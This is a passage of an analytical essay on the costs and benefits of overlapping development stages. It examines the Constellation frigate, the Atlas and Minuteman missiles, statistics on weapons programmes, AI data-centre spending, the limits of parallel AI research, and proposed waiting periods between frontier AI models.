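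Starting too soon was only one cause. CBO (2026), the budget office of Congress, also lists post-pandemic inflation, a shortage of skilled workers and an unrealistic first estimate. Senator Roger Wicker complained in 2024 that the Navy had changed almost 70 per cent of its requirements since signing the contract. These changes would have delayed any version of the ship and made it more expensive, but they were also the best reason to delay construction until the design had settled.

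The F-35's main problem was a fault repeated across hundreds of aircraft. The Constellation had little of this problem because the yard had built so little. The loss was mostly *L*, the money spent on something the buyer then abandons. That loss includes some of the cost of protecting the shipyard. According to Sandboxx, Navy officials plan to use $2 billion to find Fincantieri other work and to train and keep its employees. The Navy can therefore start early because it wants to preserve the industry, and then spend more for the same reason when the project fails.

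The early start seems to have saved no time. The original schedule allowed 44 months from the start of construction to delivery. If the yard had started in August 2025 with a finished design and kept to that schedule, it would have delivered the ship in April 2029, about when the Navy expected it anyway. The designers might not have finished by August 2025, and few yards keep to their schedules, but a later start would have let the Navy cancel the class before paying for two ships with an unfinished design.

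Both remaining frigates are still in doubt. In March 2026 the Navy told Fincantieri to stop ordering materials for them, and in July GAO reported that they were under review for possible cancellation. According to *美军护卫舰项目采购量大幅增加，30年内买79艘* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网, Fincantieri said in November that it was still building both, but there was little visible evidence of progress.

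The Navy has chosen a smaller replacement, the FF(X), based on a ship the Coast Guard already uses. It wants 79 of them by 2056. The first will have no vertical launchers for missiles and only short-range air defences. The yard should finish fitting it out in March 2031, almost five years after the Constellation was due, according to Army Recognition, a defence news site. *Shipbuilder Behind Failed Constellation Class Wants Back Into The U.S. Navy Frigate* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the Navy is also looking again for foreign frigate designs that are "production ready", and Fincantieri hopes to offer one.

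## Ballistic missiles and the statistics: does haste usually cost more?

The F-35 and the Constellation frigate make haste look expensive. General Bernard Schriever, the Air Force's missile chief in the 1950s, believed the opposite. Scherer recalled him insisting, at an informal meeting in the early 1960s, that the quickest way to develop a weapon was also the cheapest. Scherer thought he had overheads in mind, since a large team costs money every month, however little progress it makes.

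Suppose a team costs $10 million a month and needs five years to do its work in sequence, for a total of $600 million. If overlapping the stages saves a year, it saves $120 million in team costs. As long as rework costs less than that, the faster project is cheaper, even if finishing early has no other value. If rework costs $200 million, the faster project costs $80 million more. Crashing the work by adding people is less promising. If saving the same year takes a third more people, the team costs $640 million. Schriever's claim is therefore most plausible for overlaps, where a big team would otherwise wait for results. Even then, the saving is real only if the team disbands or has other useful work to do.

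Schriever was more cautious in print. In the Air University Quarterly Review (1957), he wrote that a weapon normally took about seven years to go from idea to operational use. He proposed to shorten this by developing the missile, producing it and preparing to operate it at the same time. But he thought this made sense only for a weapon promising enough to justify the risk, and he warned against applying his methods to just any programme. His main reason was to save time, and he did not promise to save money.

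### Atlas

Atlas was the first American intercontinental ballistic missile. The aircraft company Convair had worked on it at a modest pace since 1951. Then weapon designers found a way to make hydrogen bombs small enough for a missile to carry, and in May 1954 the Air Force gave Atlas its highest priority. By October, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, managers had a single calendar for the missile's components, ground installations and training.

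By the summer of 1957 the government and its contractors had built or planned nearly $500 million worth of factories and test facilities for ballistic missiles. Officers were already writing lesson plans for the crews, and this work had led to several changes in the missile and its handling equipment to suit the airmen who would use them. This is a benefit of overlap, because such changes are much cheaper to make before the missiles are finished.

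The missile was far from ready. Neufeld (1990), in an official Air Force history, dates the first flight to 11 June 1957. It ended in engine failure, as did the second, and only three of the first eight test missiles succeeded, according to Johnson (2002), in *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation*. In August 1957, two months after the first failure, the Air Force chose Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming as an operational site. Atlas D, the first version meant for service, began its test flights in April 1959 with three failures in a row. The first operational launch complex, at Vandenberg in California, was complete months before Atlas D was proven, and crews were building others there and in Wyoming and Nebraska (Federation of American Scientists' *The 6555th, Chapter III, Section 5*).

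A fault in one component could require changes to finished missiles, factory tools, ground equipment and training. Johnson describes "tremendous cost overruns" as manufacturers scrapped tooling, builders rebuilt bases and crews retrained. Someone in the business told the construction magazine ENR that a contract for a missile base was really "a permit to negotiate change orders". ENR reports that the contractor building six launchers at Warren received 110 changes to the specifications, which added $5 million or $6 million to a price of $11.7 million but delayed completion by only 30 days.

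The overrun of almost half was small beside the cost of the whole programme. In late 1956 Schriever's office put the ballistic missile budget for the 1958 fiscal year at $1.335 billion, or about $3.7 million a day. The changes at Warren cost about as much as a day and a half of that spending. Similar changes for all 13 Atlas squadrons would have cost about three weeks' spending, and the true figure was probably higher because the later bases were more elaborate. However, only part of the daily spending was overhead that a delay would have prolonged. The rest went on missiles and equipment that the Air Force needed anyway.

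The Air Force's gain is harder to judge. Strategic Air Command, which operated the country's nuclear bombers, received its first Atlas missiles in the autumn of 1959, less than five and a half years after the programme became urgent. That was more than a year and a half faster than the normal seven years. But the early missiles barely worked. The Air Force told Congress that its missiles were nearly 80 per cent reliable, while one of Schriever's deputies put the figure at 56 per cent in April 1960. That October, Strategic Air Command complained that for a whole year it had had "zero probability" of launching an Atlas and hitting a target.

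The command wanted more bombers, so it had a motive to exaggerate. But if it was even roughly right, Atlas became a usable weapon at most about seven months before May 1961, when a normal programme would have finished. In Schriever's favour, such a novel weapon might have taken much longer than seven years in the normal sequence, and even an unreliable missile may have deterred Soviet leaders, who could not be sure how unreliable it was.

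More testing before production would not have prevented all the failures. Johnson lists the causes of 13 failed Atlas D flights: four personnel errors, five random part failures, two engine problems and only two design flaws. Engineers also found that missiles on the launch pad did not match their drawings, because people hurrying to fix faults had not recorded their changes.

Schriever's organisation responded with configuration control, under which a board had to approve every change. Managers soon required engineers to estimate the cost and delay of each change before the board would consider it. The Air Force introduced the system in 1959 on Minuteman, a newer missile that used solid fuel, and Minuteman came in on cost and on schedule, even though the project was hurried. According to Time's *A Decade of Deadly Birds*, Schriever saved a full year by firing all three stages together on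 the first test, instead of testing them one at a time. Solid fuel was part of the reason for Minuteman's success, since it did away with the pumps and leaks that plagued Atlas. But Minuteman shows that a hurried project need not spend much on rework.

### A second missile

Schriever also paid for a second design. In July 1954 the Air Force's scientific advisers recommended an alternative to Atlas because they feared that its structure, which relied on internal pressure to stay rigid, might collapse under stress. Acquisition Talk's *Schriever, the Atlas ICBM, and the question of concurrency* (2020) quotes Neufeld's verdict that the fear proved unfounded, but by then the Air Force had a second missile, the more conventional Titan, with its own contractor for each major subsystem.

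Critics complained that Titan duplicated Atlas and doubled the basic cost of the missile effort, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Trevor Gardner, the civilian official who had pushed hardest for Atlas, answered that a parallel project insured against failure and saved time through competition. The duplication also had an unplanned benefit in late 1955, when the Air Force started Thor, a shorter-range missile, largely by reassigning some of the spare contractors.

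In September 1956 a council of senior officers favoured cancelling Titan to save money. Schriever objected that this could delay Atlas, because the two missiles shared much of their subsystem testing. He kept Titan, but cut the estimate for the 1958 fiscal year by $337 million, or 20 per cent. To do so he gave up 40 Atlas missiles, cancelled a Titan engine project and spread Titan's costs and operational dates over several years. Stretching a project reduces its cost in the current year, but by Schriever's reasoning about overheads it can increase the total cost.

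Titan protected the Air Force against a collapsing airframe or a failing contractor, but it shared Atlas's most serious weakness, liquid fuel. In March 1960 an Atlas exploded at Vandenberg while crews were loading propellant, and in December a Titan did the same. Both explosions destroyed the surrounding test facilities. Crews also needed time to fuel either missile before launch, whereas Minuteman could leave its silo almost at once.

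By 1965 the Air Force had retired all 130 of its deployed Atlas missiles, and by 1968 it had a thousand Minutemen. Minuteman was the more valuable alternative because it could succeed where Atlas and Titan were both weak. But Schriever could hardly have chosen it in 1954, because large solid-fuel missiles did not look feasible until about 1957.

Some of the spending on Atlas remained useful after the missiles left service. Like the Manhattan Project's K-25 plant, Atlas had a long second use, in its case launching satellites and spacecraft. By the time the last rocket based on the missile flew in 2004, Atlas had been launched 576 times, 477 of them successfully, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day of the Atlas*.

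### What RAND's economists objected to

Titan and the early missile bases both risked wasting money to save time. Economists at RAND favored the first kind of spending but distrusted the second. Nelson and Klein recommended trying several designs at once. But according to Acquisition Talk, Klein and other economists, including Kenneth Arrow and Armen Alchian, thought that production should wait until a weapon had passed thorough tests. In the 1950s, early production had tended to accompany systems analysis, the detailed planning of future weapons on paper. By the end of the decade, RAND's systems analysts had come to agree with the economists.

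The economists' position is consistent. A second prototype raises the chance that at least one design will succeed, whereas starting production early doesn't change that chance and increases the cost if the design proves wrong.

Equipping a factory for one engine also risks much more money, on much less information, than testing several rival engines at the same stage. Klein estimated that building and testing a preliminary model of a jet engine cost perhaps $5 million to $15 million, and allowed much better predictions than a design study. Serious problems could still appear after a developer had spent more than $150 million. An owner could therefore test three rival engines for $15 million to $45 million and drop two before the most expensive work began. Of 24 weapon projects that Klein's group examined, only three ended up with the engine originally chosen.

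To see how quickly developers learn, Klein also compared 35 forecasts of completion dates from eight missile programmes with what happened. In seven of the eight, the forecasts improved fairly steadily as the work went on. But early development is cheap, so halfway through a typical project the developer had spent well under half the money. An owner who waits until then to commit to production can therefore learn a lot at a modest cost.

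One objection is that some faults appear only when a factory tries to make the product. Acquisition Talk argues for some early production for this reason, along with a willingness to build, test and revise. Klein thought production problems were usually much easier to solve than development problems. Even if he was wrong, a small production line should be enough to reveal such faults.

The more serious drawback of the economists' advice is that it gives up the months Schriever wanted to save. Building several prototypes reduces the delay from choosing a bad design, but production still has to wait for the tests. Someone who believes the Soviet Union is about to gain a decisive lead may reasonably pay both for several designs and for starting production before the tests are finished, as Schriever did.

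### Fourteen weapons compared

Individual cases cannot show whether overlap usually raises costs. In *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, Glass (1988) compared 14 American weapons that entered full-scale development in the 1970s. He measured overlap as the share of initial operational testing time that the Pentagon planned for after it approved the first production. A score of 100 per cent meant that all this testing was planned for after approval.

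Glass measured cost growth by comparing the latest estimate with the original, after removing the effects of inflation and changes in the number ordered. He measured delay by dividing the slip in the date the first unit was ready for use by the planned length of the programme.

| Planned overlap | Weapons | Average overlap | Average cost, as share of original estimate | Average delay, as share of planned time |
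|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 79% | 288% | 50% |
| Medium | 5 | 45% | 233% | 71% |
| Low | 5 | 15% | 193% | 59% |

Costs rose most in the programmes with the most overlap, but the relation was weak. The correlation was 0.38, so overlap accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation in cost growth. Even if overlap had no effect, a sample of 14 programmes would show a correlation at least this strong about 18 per cent of the time. The high-overlap group's average also depends heavily on one weapon, the Copperhead artillery shell, which cost more than five times its original estimate. Without Copperhead, the group averages 208 per cent, less than the medium-overlap group.

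Overlap had practically no relation to delay. Glass reports a correlation of 0.12, but the figures in his table give minus 0.12, so programmes with more overlap tended to slip slightly less. The CH-53 helicopter, which had no overlap, had the longest delay relative to plan.

An earlier and larger comparison reached a similar result. In 1977 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed 62 programmes from 1940 onwards and found no correlation between overlap and success in meeting goals for cost, schedule or performance. But the board did not present its detailed data or definitions, so Glass could not use them to check his own findings.

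These results are weaker evidence for overlap than they seem. Delay against a plan is a poor measure of speed, because overlapped programmes start with shorter plans. Suppose a missile would take ten years in sequence and seven with overlap. If the sequential programme slips by 10 per cent and the overlapped one by 30 per cent, they take 11 years and just over nine. The overlapped programme delivers almost two years sooner despite slipping more against its plan. A correlation near zero could therefore mean that overlap saved a great deal of time or that the sequential plans were padded, and the data are not enough to tell which.

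Glass's measure of overlap also doesn't count the weapons built before testing ends. A programme that builds five aircraft during its tests can have the same score as one that builds five hundred, although a fault would cost far more to correct in five hundred aircraft. This may be one reason the relation with cost is so weak.

### Which programmes get hurried

A deeper problem with comparisons like these is that nobody assigns overlap to programmes at random. Governments hurry weapons they think they need urgently, and these are often technically ambitious. Ambitious projects are hard to price however they are run. Klein asked engineers to rate the technical advance in 22 aircraft and missiles, and found that early cost estimates were much more erratic for the bigger advances.

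An example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that difficult programmes cost 150 per cent more than planned and easy ones 50 per cent more, whether or not they overlap their stages. Suppose also that there are equal numbers of each, and that the Pentagon overlaps 80 per cent of the difficult programmes but only 20 per cent of the easy ones. The overlapped programmes then exceed their estimates by 130 per cent on average and the others by 70 per cent. Overlap seems to add 60 percentage points to the overrun, but the whole difference comes from difficulty. In Glass's sample the gap between the high and low groups was 95 points, and he did not adjust for difficulty.

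The bias can also make overlap look safer than it would be for an average programme. Schriever advised overlapping only weapons with great promise, and managers who follow this advice will overlap the programmes most likely to go well.

Glass's sample has another bias in favour of overlap, because it contains only weapons that reached the armed forces. The Army's DIVAD anti-aircraft gun went into production well before its tests were complete. The tests raised doubts about whether it worked, especially at long range, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 1985 after buying 146 guns. DIVAD is therefore missing from the 14, and the sample can show the cost of rework but not the money lost when a buyer abandons a weapon.

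People who argue from famous cases choose them even less systematically. Supporters of overlap cite the Manhattan Project, the Polaris submarine and Minuteman, and opponents cite DIVAD and the B-1B bomber. Neither side has much reason to mention Pershing I, an Army missile of the 1960s. The Pentagon approved production more than two years before field testing began, and the missile met its most important goals without significant delays or cost increases.

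American policy has tended to follow the latest memorable case. In the 1960s the Pentagon encouraged overlap by awarding single contracts that covered both development and production. In July 1969 the wings of the C-5 transport aircraft cracked, six months after the Air Force had agreed to buy a second batch. That year David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, blamed a series of failures on starting production too early, and he introduced a policy of "fly before buy". By 1977 weapons were taking longer than ever to develop, and the Defense Science Board recommended a return to overlap. After the trouble with DIVAD and the B-1B, a presidential commission led by Packard advised more testing before production.

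Congress then barred major weapons from going beyond low-rate production until they had completed initial operational testing. This rule limits overlap only if the low rate is actually low, which it was not for the F-35.

To get better evidence, Glass proposed that the Pentagon also prepare a plan with little or no overlap for each of its most urgent overlapped programmes, and revise that plan as engineers learned more about the weapon. Congress already required similar paired estimates when the Pentagon wanted to sign multi-year contracts. If the alternative plan turned out to be cheaper and no later, the overlap had failed. Glass acknowledged that the extra plans would take substantial work. They would also still be estimates, often prepared by the same officials who wanted to hurry.

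## Artificial intelligence: capacity bought early, and the limits of adding researchers

Taxpayers paid for most of the missiles, fighters and vaccines that governments rushed. Companies building AI data centres are making the same kind of bet on a larger scale, with their shareholders' money. They order chips, power and buildings for AI models that nobody has designed yet, and hope that enough customers will pay to use the models.

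Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. That was 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Their plans for the whole year have also grown:

| Company | 2026 plan in January | 2026 plan in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn |
| Google | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
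| Meta | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |
| Microsoft | $140bn or more (estimate) | $170bn |
| Total | $640bn or more | $720–740bn |

Some of this money goes to other things, such as Amazon's warehouses. But the total is nearly three times what it was two years ago, and investors are waiting to see when it will bring in a return (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Microsoft lowered its July plan by $5 billion because other firms were late in delivering capacity, so for now it has more money than it can turn into data centres.

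The companies have promised far more than they have spent. The four and Oracle have together committed over $3 trillion to leases, buildings, energy and equipment in the coming years, with some commitments running for decades, according to الاقتصادية's *شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى تخصص 3 تريليونات دولار للإنفاق على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), an article in a Saudi business newspaper. According to an AI-generated summary of the same news, 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026), Alphabet, Google's parent company, has committed over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its figure a year earlier, and Meta has committed over $800 billion.

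Companies commit so early because construction is slow. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, note that Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus computing cluster in just over four months, when even 16 months would normally be very impressive. Power plants are harder to build quickly. Past projects suggest that a plant of more than three gigawatts takes about five years, so a company that wants that much new power for a data centre in 2031 has to start now, several generations of AI models in advance. South (2026), in *3 Cloud Giants Are Pouring Billions Into AI*, describes the cloud companies as locking in land, power and chips years before any revenue arrives.

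### What it costs to be early

Chips keep getting better, so a company that buys them too soon pays more than necessary. Berg and Ho assume that a dollar buys about 30 per cent more computing each year. A company that orders $10 billion of chips one year early could have bought the same computing power for about $7.7 billion by waiting. Ordering early costs it $2.3 billion, or about $190 million for each month gained.

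That assumes the customers come. Suppose there is one chance in five that they don't, and that the company can then sell its chips for half of what it paid. The early order now breaks even when a month is worth about $300 million, or about $400 million if nobody will buy the chips.

The resale price is the uncertain part of this calculation. A company whose own AI products fail can rent its chips to a more successful rival, whereas a failed vaccine was of little use to anyone. But if demand for AI is disappointing everywhere, all the owners will be trying to rent out their chips at the same time. Four companies betting separately on the same market are less diversified than they appear, just as ten battery materials are if they all need the same electrolyte.

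Shareholders would take the first loss. A company that has signed a long lease owes the rent whether or not it has customers. Landlords, lenders and power companies also lose money if the company cannot pay, which is a bigger worry with a young AI company than with Alphabet, whose other businesses are very profitable. AI companies are in roughly the position Pfizer was in when it built at its own risk in 2020, except that they have no government order to make the risk worth taking.

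Another difference from vaccines is that AI companies in a race may spend too much to finish sooner, while vaccine companies left to themselves would probably have spent too little. An AI company that finishes first gains partly by taking customers from its rivals, so finishing a month earlier can be worth more to the company than to society as a whole.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

People who expect very rapid AI progress often cite the Manhattan Project. In "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that by about 2026 or 2027 officials in Washington would be asking whether they needed a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Later in 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China made such a project its top recommendation.

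Berg and Ho, of the research institute Epoch AI, estimated what a project of that kind could achieve. At its peak the Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of American output, which would have been about $122 billion a year in 2025. The Apollo moon programme took 0.8 per cent, or $244 billion. They assumed that the government would spend at Apollo's rate for three years and gather the country's AI chips into a single project. They concluded that by the end of 2027 the project could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4. That would be about two years ahead of the trend.

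Such a project would need the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips and 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought the power was manageable, since developers already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could also use the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first, as it did for vaccine makers' orders of filters and plastic bags.

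Private companies' spending has since passed that budget. The four largest will spend about three times Apollo's share in 2026, though that spending is worldwide and not only on AI. More federal money would therefore add less than it would have in 2025. A national project could still put all the chips in one place, and Berg and Ho estimated that this alone would gain about a year, half of the total time gained.

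But merging the laboratories would mean giving up parallel paths, whereas General Groves spent much of his money on pursuing several at once. Berg and Ho use the Manhattan Project to measure how much a determined country will spend, but the figure doesn't show how much time the money bought. They acknowledge that some of the work has to happen in sequence, because engineers scale up through a series of smaller experiments and trial runs. They suspect this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected.

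The Washington Examiner opinion article *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* argues that the vaccine programme is a better model. Its author took part in a forecasting exercise whose participants ruled out a second Manhattan Project because of the current administration's view of the government's role in the economy. They also found that private AI laboratories were badly protected against spies, and the author wants the government to protect them. This seems sensible, but it has little in common with Operation Warp Speed. AI companies, unlike most of the vaccine makers, are already building at their own risk.

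The vaccine programme's other advantage, years of earlier research, may be more relevant. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends designing institutions and testing useful AI tools now, so that governments need less time when they face urgent decisions. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves itself faster and faster. This preparation costs little compared with a data centre, and it shortens a stage that would be hard to speed up later.

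### Ten times as many researchers

AI models already do part of the research that leads to the next models. If they come to do all of it, a company with enough chips could run millions of them as researchers. The speedup would depend on how well they can work in parallel.

Economists often assume that progress is proportional to N^λ, where N is the number of researchers and λ (lambda) measures how well the work divides. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is lower, they make less than twice as much, because some of the extra researchers repeat others' work or wait for its results. This shortfall is called a parallelisation penalty.

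| λ | Progress with 10 times as many researchers | Progress with 100 times as many | Researchers needed for 10 times the progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | 10 times as many |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 32 times | 22 times as many |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 100 times as many |
| 0.25 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 10,000 times as many |

The answer depends heavily on λ, and these values are only illustrations. A value that fits human scientists may be wrong for AI, since copies of one model can share all their information at once but tend to make the same mistakes.

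Researchers who each think ten times faster are worth more than ten times as many researchers. A faster researcher can build on her own earlier results without coordinating with anyone, so if the work is all thinking, progress is ten times as fast whatever λ is. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner points out that a company could run fewer copies of its automated researchers, "only" a million, and might thereby raise their speed from about 5 times a human's to about 100 times.

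Suppose that making each copy 20 times faster means running a hundredth as many. The company gets a fifth as much thinking in total. But if λ is 0.5, having fewer copies divides the rate of progress by 10 while the extra speed multiplies it by 20, so research goes twice as fast. The trade speeds up research whenever λ is below about 0.65.

Researchers who think faster still have to wait for experiments. If a round of research takes five days of thinking and then a five-day training run, researchers who think ten times faster finish it in five and a half days instead of ten. That makes progress 1.8 times as fast, and even infinitely fast thinking could only double the original pace.

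Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the usual formula overstates how much adding researchers can speed up progress, however low λ is. As long as λ is above zero, the formula implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. For example, if a hundred engineers can double a robot factory's productivity in a year, the formula with λ at 0.5 implies that 2.8 billion times as many could do it in ten minutes. They couldn't, because they would have to think of improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

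Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how many researchers can do useful work at once. The ceiling depends on what he calls parallelization technology, which is anything that helps divide research and combine the results. Examples include an accurate simulator of the factory, which would let engineers test many changes at the same time, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

What happens after AI takes over AI research depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it keeps up with the number of researchers, the standard prediction of an explosion holds. If it rises more slowly, but still faster than technology as a whole, the explosion comes later. If it rises even more slowly, progress might be faster than today's but not accelerate indefinitely. Trammell thinks a large speed-up is likely in any case. He expects a big one-off gain when AI researchers replace human ones, because new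 copies need no training and can read each other's results immediately.

The main weakness of AI research teams is that their members are too alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developing several designs in parallel has the same problem when the designs are similar enough to fail together. Trammell expects developers to make AI teams more varied over time.

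Evidence on any of this is scarce. Trammell says the ceiling has barely been studied. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, to find the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work. The best recent figure measures how much progress has sped up, but not why. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

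Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that progress is about 1.7 times as fast with AI. If λ were 0.5, Anthropic would need almost three times as many human researchers to get the same speedup. Lifland and colleagues work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the estimate led all of them to predict that AI would probably be able to replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows down.

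### Experiments that take their own time

Even people who expect a great deal from AI usually accept that some research steps must happen in sequence and can only go so fast. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that experiments on cells and animals, and human trials, take time however clever the scientists are. He still expected AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. That speed-up of about ten times is modest for what he imagined as a country of geniuses in a data centre. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he still thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years.

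Optimists reply that better simulation and better choice of experiments can reduce the minimum development time. Suppose researchers have five possible drugs for a disease, only one of which works, and each trial takes two years. Testing the drugs one at a time could take ten years. An AI that ranked the right drug second would cut this to four. But a rich company could already test all five at once and finish in two, so the AI would mainly save money. AI saves time that money cannot buy only when each trial has to build on the last one, or when a simulation is good enough to replace a trial. Regulators would also have to trust the simulation, and in 2020 they still required trials to wait for infections and side effects, even for vaccines built on well-understood platforms.

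AI research looks easier to hurry than medicine because most of its experiments run on computers, though it still has some real-world tests. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a model in which AI quickly gets better at choosing experiments that score well, but only slowly gets better at judging whether a good score means a useful product. In this model, AI becomes able to do nearly all white-collar work in February 2029. If both skills improve equally fast, the date is June 2027. The 20-month difference comes from a single assumption, that the second skill improves at a sixth of the speed of the first, and there is little evidence for any particular number.

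The disagreement is wider for physical technology. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests that many people who expect AGI soon but do not worry about it assume that the physical world will change slowly afterwards. She asks how many years of ordinary progress in batteries, materials or spacecraft would fit into one calendar year if AI did all the intellectual work. She thinks AI would probably invent technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two.

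AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses the American government's tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. It calculates that physical output would double roughly every year, instead of every few decades. Output would grow a thousandfold in ten years at that rate. But the estimate also suggests a minimum time for expanding industry, because an economy that needs a year to double cannot supply a hundred times as many factories within months, however good the designs are.

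Both sides are arguing without much engineering detail. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI will be, but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It proposes choosing one technology, stating how many AI workers there are and how fast they run, and estimating how long they would need. Epoch AI knows of only one public example. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour, and found that the system could double in weeks, much faster than the economy in the AI Frontiers calculation. The gap suggests that the floor may differ for each technology.

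This kind of exercise would have some value. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. But Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples, and calculating that something is possible does not establish when anyone will do it.

### A wait between models

AI laboratories also overlap the testing of one model with the development of the next. They have a strong reason to use a new model straight away to help build its successor, before anyone has had time to learn much about how the new model behaves. If it has a hidden fault, the successor may inherit it. Such a fault may be harder to trace than the one in the F-35 programme, which knew which jets had the bad part.

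*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes a legally required wait between developing a much more capable model and using it to improve the capabilities of future ones. The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. It is one of five principles for legislation, which also include outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. The aim is to stop AI from building its own successors faster than people can follow, which Amodei thinks may soon be possible. He opposes a general pause because he believes that it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and that safe AI is achievable.

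Anthropic adopted its own wait, but of only 14 days. Its staff can still use a new model for safety and security work during that time, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay helped the company move people into security and fix over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

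Two groups quickly estimated what the waits would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gave his group's median estimates for two milestones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the model from Lifland's group to estimate the delay to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), so the agreement between the two groups is not independent evidence.

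| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until it can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | – |

The delays are short because researchers keep working during the wait with the previous model, which is only a little worse. Suppose each new model makes research 30 per cent faster and a laboratory has to wait two months before using it. In those two months, researchers using the old model do as much as they would have done in about a month and a half with the new one. They lose less than half a month per model, or under three months over six models. If each model doubled the speed of research, they would lose a month each time. The wait therefore matters most when progress is fastest, which fits Amodei's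 comparison of it to a control rod in a reactor.

Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Gould and Bostock object that his proposals would not gain anything like that much time. Lifland welcomes the idea but wants a longer wait, and believes that making superintelligence safe will take many years. He would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher, comparing the industry to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon,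 and Anthropic's 14 days to slowing to 85.

These critics are right that the wait adds little calendar time. It may still be useful if testers can find the worst faults in a few weeks, because it guarantees them those weeks before the model starts work on its successor. Nobody has shown that 14 days, or even 90, is long enough. Lifland's estimates are also generous, as he says, because they apply the wait to every small improvement from January 2027. Amodei's version covers only significantly more capable models, so a company might avoid it by improving its models in small steps.

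Other critics worry about who would gain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of regulation but small companies with many custom models cannot. This objection is weaker against the waiting period than against regulation in general. According to Parekh, the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and a wait would most hurt whoever has the best new model. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had objected to Amodei's September essay for a different reason. He did not want Anthropic's chief executive to decide how fast the industry should go, because the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

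China is the hardest problem for a wait that applies only in the United States. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed the most capable systems by 3.5 to 5 months, it would use up about 30 to 80 percent of that lead, unless Chinese laboratories also slowed down. Lifland concludes that a slowdown long enough to matter needs an agreement with China. Amodei also wants cooperation with China on safety, but he would keep American controls on chip exports to protect the lead.

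Competition within the United States is nearly as tight, and the leading laboratories are seldom more than a few months apart. In a follow-up post, Parekh (2026) notes that OpenAI's proposal, published the same day, has shared limits on capability but no waiting period or means of enforcement. Amodei argues that only a law can make every company comply, and Congress has not passed one. Until it does, a company that waits 60 days by itself gives its rivals two months to use their newest models, which probably explains why Anthropic chose 14 days.
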